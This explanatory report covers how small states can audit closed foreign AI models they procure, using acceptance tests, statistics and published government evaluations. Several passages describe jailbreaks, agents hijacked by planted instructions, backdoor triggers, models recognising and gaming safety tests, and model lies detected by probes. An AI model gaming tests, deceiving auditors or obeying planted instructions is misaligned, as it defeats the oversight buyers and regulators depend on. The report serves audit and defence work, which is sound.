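# How Governments with Little Machine-Learning Expertise Can Audit the Foreign AI Systems They Buy

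## What does a government get when it buys a closed foreign model?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. To train the model, a company runs a program that processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well and responds in the way the company wants. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights secret and sells only the use of them. The customer sends text over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs, and receives a reply. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the file, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, although the training data usually stays secret.

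A government that buys a closed foreign model gets access to a service, without a copy of the model. Public buyers are used to inspecting what they pay for, as when an engineer takes apart a water pump or an accountant goes through a ledger. An official with a subscription to a closed model can only type in questions and read the answers. An audit examines whether the system does what the buyer or the law requires. Small states have to arrange one with few specialists and little bargaining power as customers.

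### Who buys what

Several small states have signed agreements with the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a model called Claude. In February 2026 the government of Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic that covers education, health and the public sector. Government developers use Claude under the agreement. In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation describes the memorandum as a framework for fitting technical support, training and AI deployment to national priorities.

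Dominic Smith, Trinidad and Tobago's minister of public administration and artificial intelligence, announced a partnership with OpenAI and said that only six countries had joined the company's programme, according to TTT's *Government Confirms Partnership With OpenAI*. TTT reported that Smith's ministry and the education ministry signed an agreement on 28 May 2026, ahead of a rollout of business and classroom versions of ChatGPT and of Grammarly, a writing assistant.

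Malta's deal serves citizens rather than public offices. OpenAI offers a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, to every Maltese citizen who completes a course developed by the University of Malta (OpenAI, 2026). Euronews (2026) lists similar arrangements in Iceland, where all teachers have access to Claude, and in Greece, where OpenAI is bringing its technology to secondary schools and start-ups. Chile, a much larger country, followed on 17 November 2026 with a memorandum in which OpenAI agrees to support AI adoption in public administration and to build civil servants' skills. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement is non-binding and sets no investment, with details to come later.

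These are mostly statements of intent, and some of the products are free or nearly free. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* discusses offers by OpenAI and Anthropic to sell to the US government for as little as one dollar, and argues that such prices entrench a company in the state's routines until it becomes hard to switch to a competitor. A small state also loses leverage, because an office that pays next to nothing has no payment to withhold when it wants questions answered.

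Even large, wealthy countries can depend on foreign technology companies. Nearly every public body in the United Kingdom relies on large American cloud companies, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). A government that builds its own tools can still depend on a foreign model. The British government wrote a program called Consult to sort the public's responses to consultations, but it runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as Privacy International notes.

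### One purchase, link by link

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a benefits office in a country of half a million people buys an AI assistant from a local reseller to answer claimants' questions about housing support and draft letters for caseworkers.

Of everyone in the chain, only the office has the benefit rules, the case files and the complaints, and only the office can eventually know which claimants it wrongly turned away. The reseller knows the price, the settings it chose for the office and its resale terms, but it may know little more about the technology than the office does.

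A product company, perhaps in another country, wrote the assistant that the reseller sells. Its staff know which model the assistant uses and when they last switched models. They also wrote the standing instructions sent to the model with every question, and they decide which documents the assistant searches before it replies. A cloud host runs the product in its data centres and has records of where the machines are, what traffic passed through them and who had access. The model developer has the weights, the training data, its own test results and the history of every change. "Supplier" can mean either the product company or the model developer, since both sell the model or something built on it.

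The office has a contract with the reseller and usually with no other company in the supply chain. A question about training data would have to pass through three companies, each with customers to protect and its own reasons to answer briefly.

The model is the file of weights, and the system is everything the office uses: the model plus the instructions, the searchable documents, the filters and the screen. British records of government AI tools illustrate the difference. The Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a writing aid for government communicators, combines a language model with the government's own communication policies and standards. *Redbox*, a now-closed document tool from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), let users switch from one model to another while the rest of the tool stayed the same.

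The distinction helps locate the source of a fault. Suppose the assistant tells a widow that she does not qualify for housing support when she does. The office may have uploaded last year's income limits. The product company may have instructed the model to keep replies short, so it left out the exception for widows. Or the model may handle her language poorly because of training done years earlier on another continent. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but a different organisation holds the evidence in each.

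The last party in the chain is one the office never chose to deal with, the government of the country where the developer is based. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5.21 p.m. in Washington and 11.21 p.m. in Kigali, Anthropic received a US government order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The cut-off also covered access through Amazon, whose cloud division said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

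A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but each concerned specific customers, and an order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent. The order stayed in force for eighteen days, until 30 June, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

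One short episode is weak evidence of how often cut-offs will happen. Anthropic's other models kept running, so an office whose assistant used an older Claude model would have noticed nothing. But the episode shows that a customer can lose access within an evening, on grounds it cannot read, because of a decision by a party with which it has no contract. OpenAI reports that Chile's agreement has the support of an export programme run by the US Department of Commerce, so the department that sent the June letter now also helps to promote the sale.

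### Levels of access and kinds of audit

What an examiner can find out depends first on what the examiner can reach. Auditors of AI distinguish four levels.

| Access | What the examiner can reach | What that allows with the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, and nothing more | Sending in invented claims and reading the replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, but not the weights | Seeing also how probable each word of a reply was, and so which answers were near-guesses |
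| White-box | The weights, and the internal signals of the model as it runs | Tracing what happens inside the model when it produces a refusal, or retraining a copy to see what surfaces |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training information, logs and staff, rather than the model itself | Reading the record of version changes, or questioning the engineer who wrote the standing instructions |

Each of the first three kinds of access gives an examiner more than the one before. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an examiner can have it with or without any of the others. It may be the most usable of the four for a buyer without machine-learning staff, because a lawyer or an ordinary auditor can read a change log. White-box access demands the most skill, because someone who opens the file of weights sees billions of unlabeled numbers rather than written instructions like the source code of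 ordinary software.

Audits also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the supplier examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the buyer or a funder commissions the examination, with the cooperation of those who run the system. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both supplier and buyer examines the system. The supplier's own staff are the least independent auditors but have every kind of access, while an outside body may have only black-box access.

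Anthropic writes that, in the weeks before the launch of Fable 5, its internal teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private outside organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. They were testing whether someone could trick the model into helping with misuse such as cyberattacks, so their results would not tell a benefits office how the model handles housing claims.

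### Five things to check

The office's own questions come down to five.

1. *The system works for the local population and language.* A high average score on examinations in English carries little information about a claim written in Maltese or Kinyarwanda, under rules that the country amended last spring. The stakes can be a good deal higher than a housing letter. Rwanda's agreement covers support for the health ministry's work on malaria, maternal mortality and cervical cancer.

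2. *The system does not change unannounced.* Model substitution means serving a different model, or a changed version, under the same product name. The product company can do it to save money and the developer can do it to fix a fault, and in both cases the office's screen looks as it did the day before. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that a strong result on a single test is insufficient because suppliers go on updating their models. They write about diplomacy and war, but the point holds for any office that tests once, before signing.

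3. *Data goes only where the parties agreed.* A claimant's message about debts or illness passes through every company in the chain, and any of them may keep a copy. OpenAI stores business customers' data for up to 30 days, by Privacy International's account of its policy, and does not train on it. These terms can move with the product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 it began to require 30-day retention of customer data, so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. An office that upgraded to the new model would have changed its data handling too, perhaps without anyone there having decided to.

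4. *Nobody can cut off the service without warning.* The order of June 2026 is the plainest case. A developer can also withdraw an old model or fall out with the product company. The harm depends on how quickly the office could go back to paper or move to another supplier, which is partly within its own control.

5. *The system contains no hidden behaviour that serves the supplier or another state.* This could be a slant, such as recommending the supplier's other products or going easy on a particular government. It could also be a backdoor, meaning a response that training has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains some trigger.

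The return of Fable 5 illustrates how hard it is for a buyer to detect hidden behaviour. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The remark is not evidence that anyone planted hidden behaviour, and the government's stated worry about misuse would explain it. But a foreign customer who used Fable 5 in early June and again in July would have had black-box access both times, with no direct way to see whether the weights had changed.

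The five risks call for different kinds of checking. Poor performance and hidden behaviour are properties of the system as it stands, and an examiner with enough access and skill could in principle find them. Unannounced changes, misdirected data and a sudden cut-off depend on what companies and governments do after the purchase. White-box access on the day of signing would not show whether any of these will happen, because the weights contain no information about future updates or US government orders.

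### Who could do the checking

In most small states, the people closest to these questions are purchasing officers. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) held workshops and other sessions with eleven countries and territories. The central finding of its report *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) is that many of the decisions that matter most for AI are made through procurement offices, supplier contracts, software update cycles and the informal choices of civil servants who have no clear guidance, more than through national AI strategies.

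Participants in Trinidad and Tobago, one of the eleven, pointed out that a government can set conditions in a contract before it has any AI law, which gives it more control than waiting for legislation would. UNDP also found that oversight of AI in the country is spread over several institutions, which makes it hard to coordinate. The ministry that is bringing ChatGPT into the public service is also one of the institutions working out how to govern it.

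Data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe, according to Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state and former chief information officer in the Maldives. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, he writes that a small state that wants a national digital identity system may find only two credible suppliers, and that its contract is "a rounding error to a global supplier". Its data may already be in a foreign cloud that it cannot leave without breaking a service. He describes a minister who must choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early warning at all, and who will naturally take the model.

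Richer countries have a milder form of the same problem. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* draws on interviews and workshops with more than 50 practitioners and experts, and concludes that many agencies buy ready-made AI tools without the expertise to check suppliers' claims. All of this evidence is testimony rather than a count of cases, and it comes from people who want procurement to change. Shareef is promoting his own framework, and the Partnership is promoting a buyer's guide. Still, an international agency, a former minister and a procurement charity reached much the same view in different ways.

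Shareef also predicts that the smallest island countries will never be able to audit a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) without partners. That is hard to dispute for white-box work. It is less convincing for checking whether the assistant gets housing claims right, because the office has the rules, the case files and staff who speak the language, and the developer has none of them.

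## What can a buyer learn by testing a model from outside?

Behavioural testing means judging a model by its answers to chosen inputs. It requires only black-box access, which every customer already has, so the benefits office can start without asking the reseller, the product company or the developer for anything. Testing works best for checking whether the assistant gets housing claims right in the languages that claimants use. It can also reveal whether an update has changed the assistant's behaviour, and some kinds of political slant. It cannot show where claimants' data goes or whether the service will remain available.

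### Building an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial a product must pass before the buyer uses it. For the benefits assistant, it resembles a school exam with a marking scheme, and officials who know nothing about machine learning can write most of it. The closest official examples are two joint exercises by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from places including Singapore, Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of chatbots in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Both exercises tested safety rather than casework,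 but much of what went wrong in them would also happen in a benefits office.

The office first draws 300 enquiries and claims at random from its own files for the past year. It doesn't ask staff to choose them, because people tend to remember the strange cases. Staff remove names and identity numbers, since test questions pass through the same companies as real ones. They can add a second batch of hard cases, such as a widow who qualifies under an exception or a family whose claim spans a change in the income limits. The two batches need separate scores because only the random one can be used to estimate how often the assistant will be wrong in daily use. The hard batch shows which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

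Experienced caseworkers then write the correct answer to each case, including the points a reply must contain, before anyone sees the assistant's answer. A second caseworker answers the same cases independently. Where the two disagree, the rule may be unclear, and the office has to settle what it means or drop the case. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such ambiguities early. In their exercise, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and the answer decides whether the agent passes or fails.

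The office sets the pass mark before it runs any tests, because once a product has scored 88 percent and the minister has announced it, people will find reasons to treat 88 as enough. In its evaluation of a Chinese model, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, similarly committed to a set of tests in advance so that it could not pick them by their results (CAISI, 2026). The office needs a stricter mark for serious errors, because telling an eligible claimant that she will get nothing is worse than writing a clumsy sentence. It also needs to know its own error rate. If caseworkers under normal pressure get 6 percent of the sample wrong, an assistant that gets 4 percent wrong looks fairly good by comparison.

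A buyer should test the whole product as staff will use it, with the same standing instructions and documents. The wording of the instructions alone can change a score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the model's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt from the developer. Results also vary from one run to the next, so Vij and colleagues advise running a test several times.

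Scorers should not know whose answer they are reading. The office can mix the assistant's replies with replies from caseworkers and a rival product, and remove anything that gives away the source. It can also have two people mark each reply, since people mark inconsistently. In the ten-language exercise, markers sometimes changed their verdict when they came back to the same prompt.

After scoring, the office splits the results by language, age, disability and any other ground on which the law forbids discrimination. If a tenth of claimants write in a minority language, a system that averages 95 percent correct could be getting 98 percent right in the majority language and 70 percent in the minority one.

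The office repeats the test after every announced update, and also on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced ones. It compares the answers case by case. Suppose 14 answers have gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, a split at least this lopsided would turn up about 3 percent of the time, so the office has good reason to ask the supplier what happened. Running the test twice on the first day shows how many answers change on their own. The office also holds some cases back for later rounds, because a supplier that keeps its logs has every question the office has sent.

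Very little of this needs an AI specialist. A statistician from the national statistics office can draw the sample and calculate the margins of error in a day or two. An ordinary programmer can write a script to submit the questions, or clerks can paste them in by hand. Adversarial testing, which means trying to trick the assistant into revealing files or ignoring its instructions, requires someone trained in security or machine learning. So does using an AI model to score the answers.

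Testing mainly takes up caseworkers' time. If writing an answer takes fifteen minutes, checking it takes five, and each of two scorers needs five minutes per reply, 300 cases take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. Later rounds need only the 50 hours of scoring. A test with 3,000 cases would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year, so a small office will not run one often.

### How many cases are enough?

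Suppose the assistant fails on 1 case in every 100. The chance that it gets one random case right is 0.99, and the chance that it gets 300 right in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.05. A run of 300 cases without a failure would therefore be surprising if the failure rate were 1 percent, and more surprising if it were higher. After such a run, statisticians would say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For any test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately.

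The same calculation gives the number of cases needed to catch a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test of 300 cases will probably miss it.

| Random cases tested | If none fails, the failure rate is below (95 percent confidence) | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 fault at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 3 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 26 percent |
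| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 95 percent |

Most real products will make some errors in a test. If the assistant gets 15 of 300 cases wrong, its measured error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 8 percent. Because of this uncertainty, the pass mark depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose the office wants an error rate of no more than 5 percent and requires 95 percent confidence. If the supplier has to prove that the product meets this standard, it may get at most 8 of the 300 cases wrong, but if the office has to prove that the product falls short, it can reject it only at 22 errors or more. A result between 9 and 21 errors is not enough to prove either.

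*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this choice to the burden of proof in law, because whatever the test presumes stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. A buyer should put the burden on the supplier, and write that down before the test. The drawback is that a decent product with a true error rate of 3 percent would fail the 8-error test slightly more than half the time. A larger sample would reduce that risk.

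Splitting the results leaves fewer cases in each group. If 30 of the 300 cases are in the minority language and the assistant gets them all right, the office knows only that the failure rate in that language is below roughly 10 percent. It would do better to add cases in that language, but even 200 in each language leave a good deal of doubt. If the assistant gets 92 percent right in one and 85 percent in the other, the real difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percentage points. The national institutes had the same problem. Seah and colleagues had 156 tasks per language, so a 2 percent gap amounted to about three tasks, and they warn against drawing firm statistical conclusions from so few.

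All these figures hold only for cases like the ones sampled. If last year's files contain no claims from refugees, a perfect score is not evidence of how the model handles refugees' claims. Nor is it evidence of how the model will handle claims under next year's rules. Testing three times as many cases from the same files would not fill either gap.

### Tests in local languages

In the ten-language exercise, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human markers judged whether each reply was safe and relevant.

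On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Scores in other languages were usually a little lower than in English, and stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of it. But at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about 50 percent of the time against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, so a Kenyan ministry that chose between them on English results could have chosen badly. Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

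Markers also found failures that a score does not show. When a model was asked in Telugu about the parentage of a person from Yokohama, it produced incomprehensible text and then switched to English to discuss an American film star living in Reykjavik. Models sometimes opened with a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. The team adapted the prompts to Hong Kong but judged the replies by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse. Housing law varies at least as much from place to place. A benefits office should collect its cases in each language from people who wrote in that language, and use translation only to fill gaps.

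These exercises also tested using a second AI model to mark the answers, a shortcut that will tempt any office short of staff. In the chatbot tests, the AI judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 8.3 percent in French. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The chatbot explained what the test required and added some cautions. The AI judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because it helped the user.

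Agents were harder to grade than chatbots and scored lower. Seah and colleagues report tests of two models on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The average pass rates were about 46 and 23 percent. AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, partly because of faults in the simulated tools. The chatbot exercise used different models and tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, if the product company offers to let the assistant update claimants' records as well as answer questions, the office should treat that as a new product and test it again from the beginning.

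### What governments have found in foreign models

The largest body of published government testing of foreign models comes from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their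 task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI published these results with a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that they show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". For buyers outside the United States, American AI is foreign too. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 and supports OpenAI's agreement with Chile. That is a reason to be wary of how CAISI chooses which models to examine and how it presents the results, but less of a reason to doubt the measurements, some of which use public benchmarks that others can repeat.

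Later evaluations also became more detailed and less one-sided. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. A developer may have picked tests that favor its model, or public questions may have been in the training data, and CAISI's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the benefits office has an advantage it may not appreciate, because its 300 cases come from its own files and no developer has had the chance to prepare for them.

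Test findings go out of date quickly. In 2025 CAISI reported that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to run than DeepSeek's best model. By spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, resisted all 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, although American closed models took longer to hijack with attacks that CAISI developed for each model. A ministry that had concluded from the 2025 report that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 ten months later.

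Even expert bodies have to work with small samples and limited access. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the week after its release and before the company had published the weights. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a selection of tests, all on hacking. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on 41 tasks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) gives it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. That gap is too large to be explained by the small sample, but smaller gaps may not be. GLM-5.2 scored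 24 percent on the same tasks in this assessment and 21 percent in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier.

A small state can reuse some of this work for free, especially the results on hijacking, which matter if an assistant reads claimants' emails. But it cannot assume that all the results apply to the system it buys. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that the supplier's online service may behave differently. It tested the capabilities of American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot buy. The questions on hacking, mathematics and science also have little to do with housing support.

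Officials can test for political slant themselves. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a simple test of three Chinese chatbots, using just over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that language did matter for questions about other countries' politics, with substantial use of Chinese official framing rising from 24 percent of answers in English to 59 percent in another language. Moonshot's Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of answers on sensitive topics, whichever country the question was about.

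This kind of slant can also reach a buyer who never chose a Chinese product. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found in tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance. A foreign ministry could write a hundred such questions in an afternoon. It would be sensible to put them to American models too, along with questions about American interests. This method can detect only the slants that somebody thinks to ask about.

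### Is black-box access enough?

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on tests like these. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that when the stakes are high, examiners need access to the model's internal workings (white-box access), to information about how it was built and deployed (outside-the-box access), or both. Examiners testing from outside can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Examiners who have the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, and they can retrain a copy, which may show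 abilities that normal use does not bring out.

Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model yields firm evidence about the product on sale. They therefore call black-box access the minimum that any auditor should have, and liken it to crash-testing a car. The method suits a small buyer because it needs little technical skill, works unchanged when the developer replaces the model with a new design, and lets the auditor try situations that have not yet happened. They concede that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and that some audits need more than black-box access.

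The two positions are compatible in principle, because a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. They disagree about what further access to ask for. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever an audit has to be rigorous, and point out that companies have lobbied against it. Cen and Alur worry that broad access exposes trade secrets and creates security risks, and think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process.

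They also make different assumptions about the supplier's honesty. Cen and Alur compare audits of software with audits of human recruiters, who can pretend to be fair while being watched, and write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true if the supplier gives the auditor the same system that everyone else gets, which is hard to confirm from outside.

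It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Some models can detect when a situation looks artificial. In the joint agent tests, one agent that had to generate false personal details wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly, and the markers counted at least seven such cases in English across the two models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American ones in a few months. This is a serious problem for staged scenarios about crime or sabotage, but it should matter less to a benefits office, because real enquiries sent through ordinary staff accounts look like ordinary work.

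Testing lets the office rule out frequent faults, but not a backdoor or other behaviour tied to a rare input. The model can pass 300 or 3,000 test cases if none of them contains the trigger.

### Trading access for data

Until recently this dispute rested mainly on argument. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho ran experiments to find out how far more test data or computing power can make up for less access. Cen also co-wrote the paper that defends black-box access as a minimum.

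The researchers use a small neural network, which they call a probe, to stand in for the auditor. They train it on examples to which they know the answer and then test it on new ones. They vary how much of the audited model the probe can access, how many queries it gets, and how large it is. At the first level of access, the probe gets only the model's output. The second level adds the numerical scores behind that output, and the third adds the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers run every combination 64 times.

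**Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which are visible without it. This is the paper's most encouraging result for a buyer without specialists. The office can compare error rates between two groups with a spreadsheet, and if the estimate is too imprecise, it can add cases instead of negotiating for access to the weights.

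In the **manipulation** test, the auditor sends one input, but the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flips but still looks plausible. The probe has to tell honest responses from swapped ones. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

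When the probe could see only the model's prediction, it stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Seeing the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who could see every layer often failed to spot the swap. With this added access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a bigger probe seldom helped.

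The benefits office's test is somewhat stronger than this probe because the office knows the right answers, so it would count any wrong ones the supplier swapped in as errors. But the office could not detect a supplier that gives good answers during the test and worse ones afterwards. The easiest defence is to leave the test unannounced and spread the cases among normal enquiries over several weeks.

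The third experiment tested how well a probe could detect lies by four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights each. An instruction hidden from the probe told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user then asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise got right. The table gives the average AUROC for three combinations.

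| Transcripts for training the probe | Hidden layers visible | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer thus improved the score slightly more than thirty times as much data did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor who wants to detect lies of this kind might ask for only one. These are averages, however, and results differed between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, and for Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator that set one access rule for all suppliers would therefore require more access than necessary from some and too little from others.

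The probes did much worse on types of lies they had not been trained on. In one new setting, a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose, and in another it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. In a third setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their normal one, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training data generally lowered scores on unfamiliar lies slightly, as did more access in some settings, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on.

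These experiments are a limited guide to policy. The models in the fairness and manipulation tests were tiny, with five input numbers each, and the lies came from a benchmark rather than a product in use. Better probes might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers who already know the truth about the models they examine, which a buyer does not. A government that wanted a lie detector for its benefits assistant would need a collection of that model's known lies, someone able to train the probe, and a supplier willing to expose a hidden layer. Even then, the detector might miss lies unlike those in the collection.

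## Does running the model on the state's own hardware make it easier to check?

The benefits office's acceptance test covers only the model that was running on the day of the test. If another company hosts the model, that company can later change it without changing its name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of model a host could substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained version, or another company's model.

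Compressing a model saves the host money and is hard to notice. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 70, which cuts the memory the host needs by about half and changes the replies only slightly. A host may also substitute a model without intending to deceive, for example by sending requests to a less busy server that runs a different version. Sometimes the supplier itself doesn't know about the change. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers worsened Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

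A state that runs the model on its own disconnected machine largely prevents outsiders from changing it, because they can't reach the file. But this doesn't necessarily make the model easier to examine. Most small offices will also start with a hosted model, where there are cheaper ways to notice a change.

### Noticing a change from outside

Developers often sell pinned versions, which carry a fixed name or date and are supposed to stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked one of them, OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change. The office should ask the product company to use a pinned version and to name it in writing. But the developer is only promising not to change the version, and that promise may not cover the servers, the filters or the product company's own instructions. It also lasts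 only as long as the developer keeps selling that version, so the contract should cover notice of updates.

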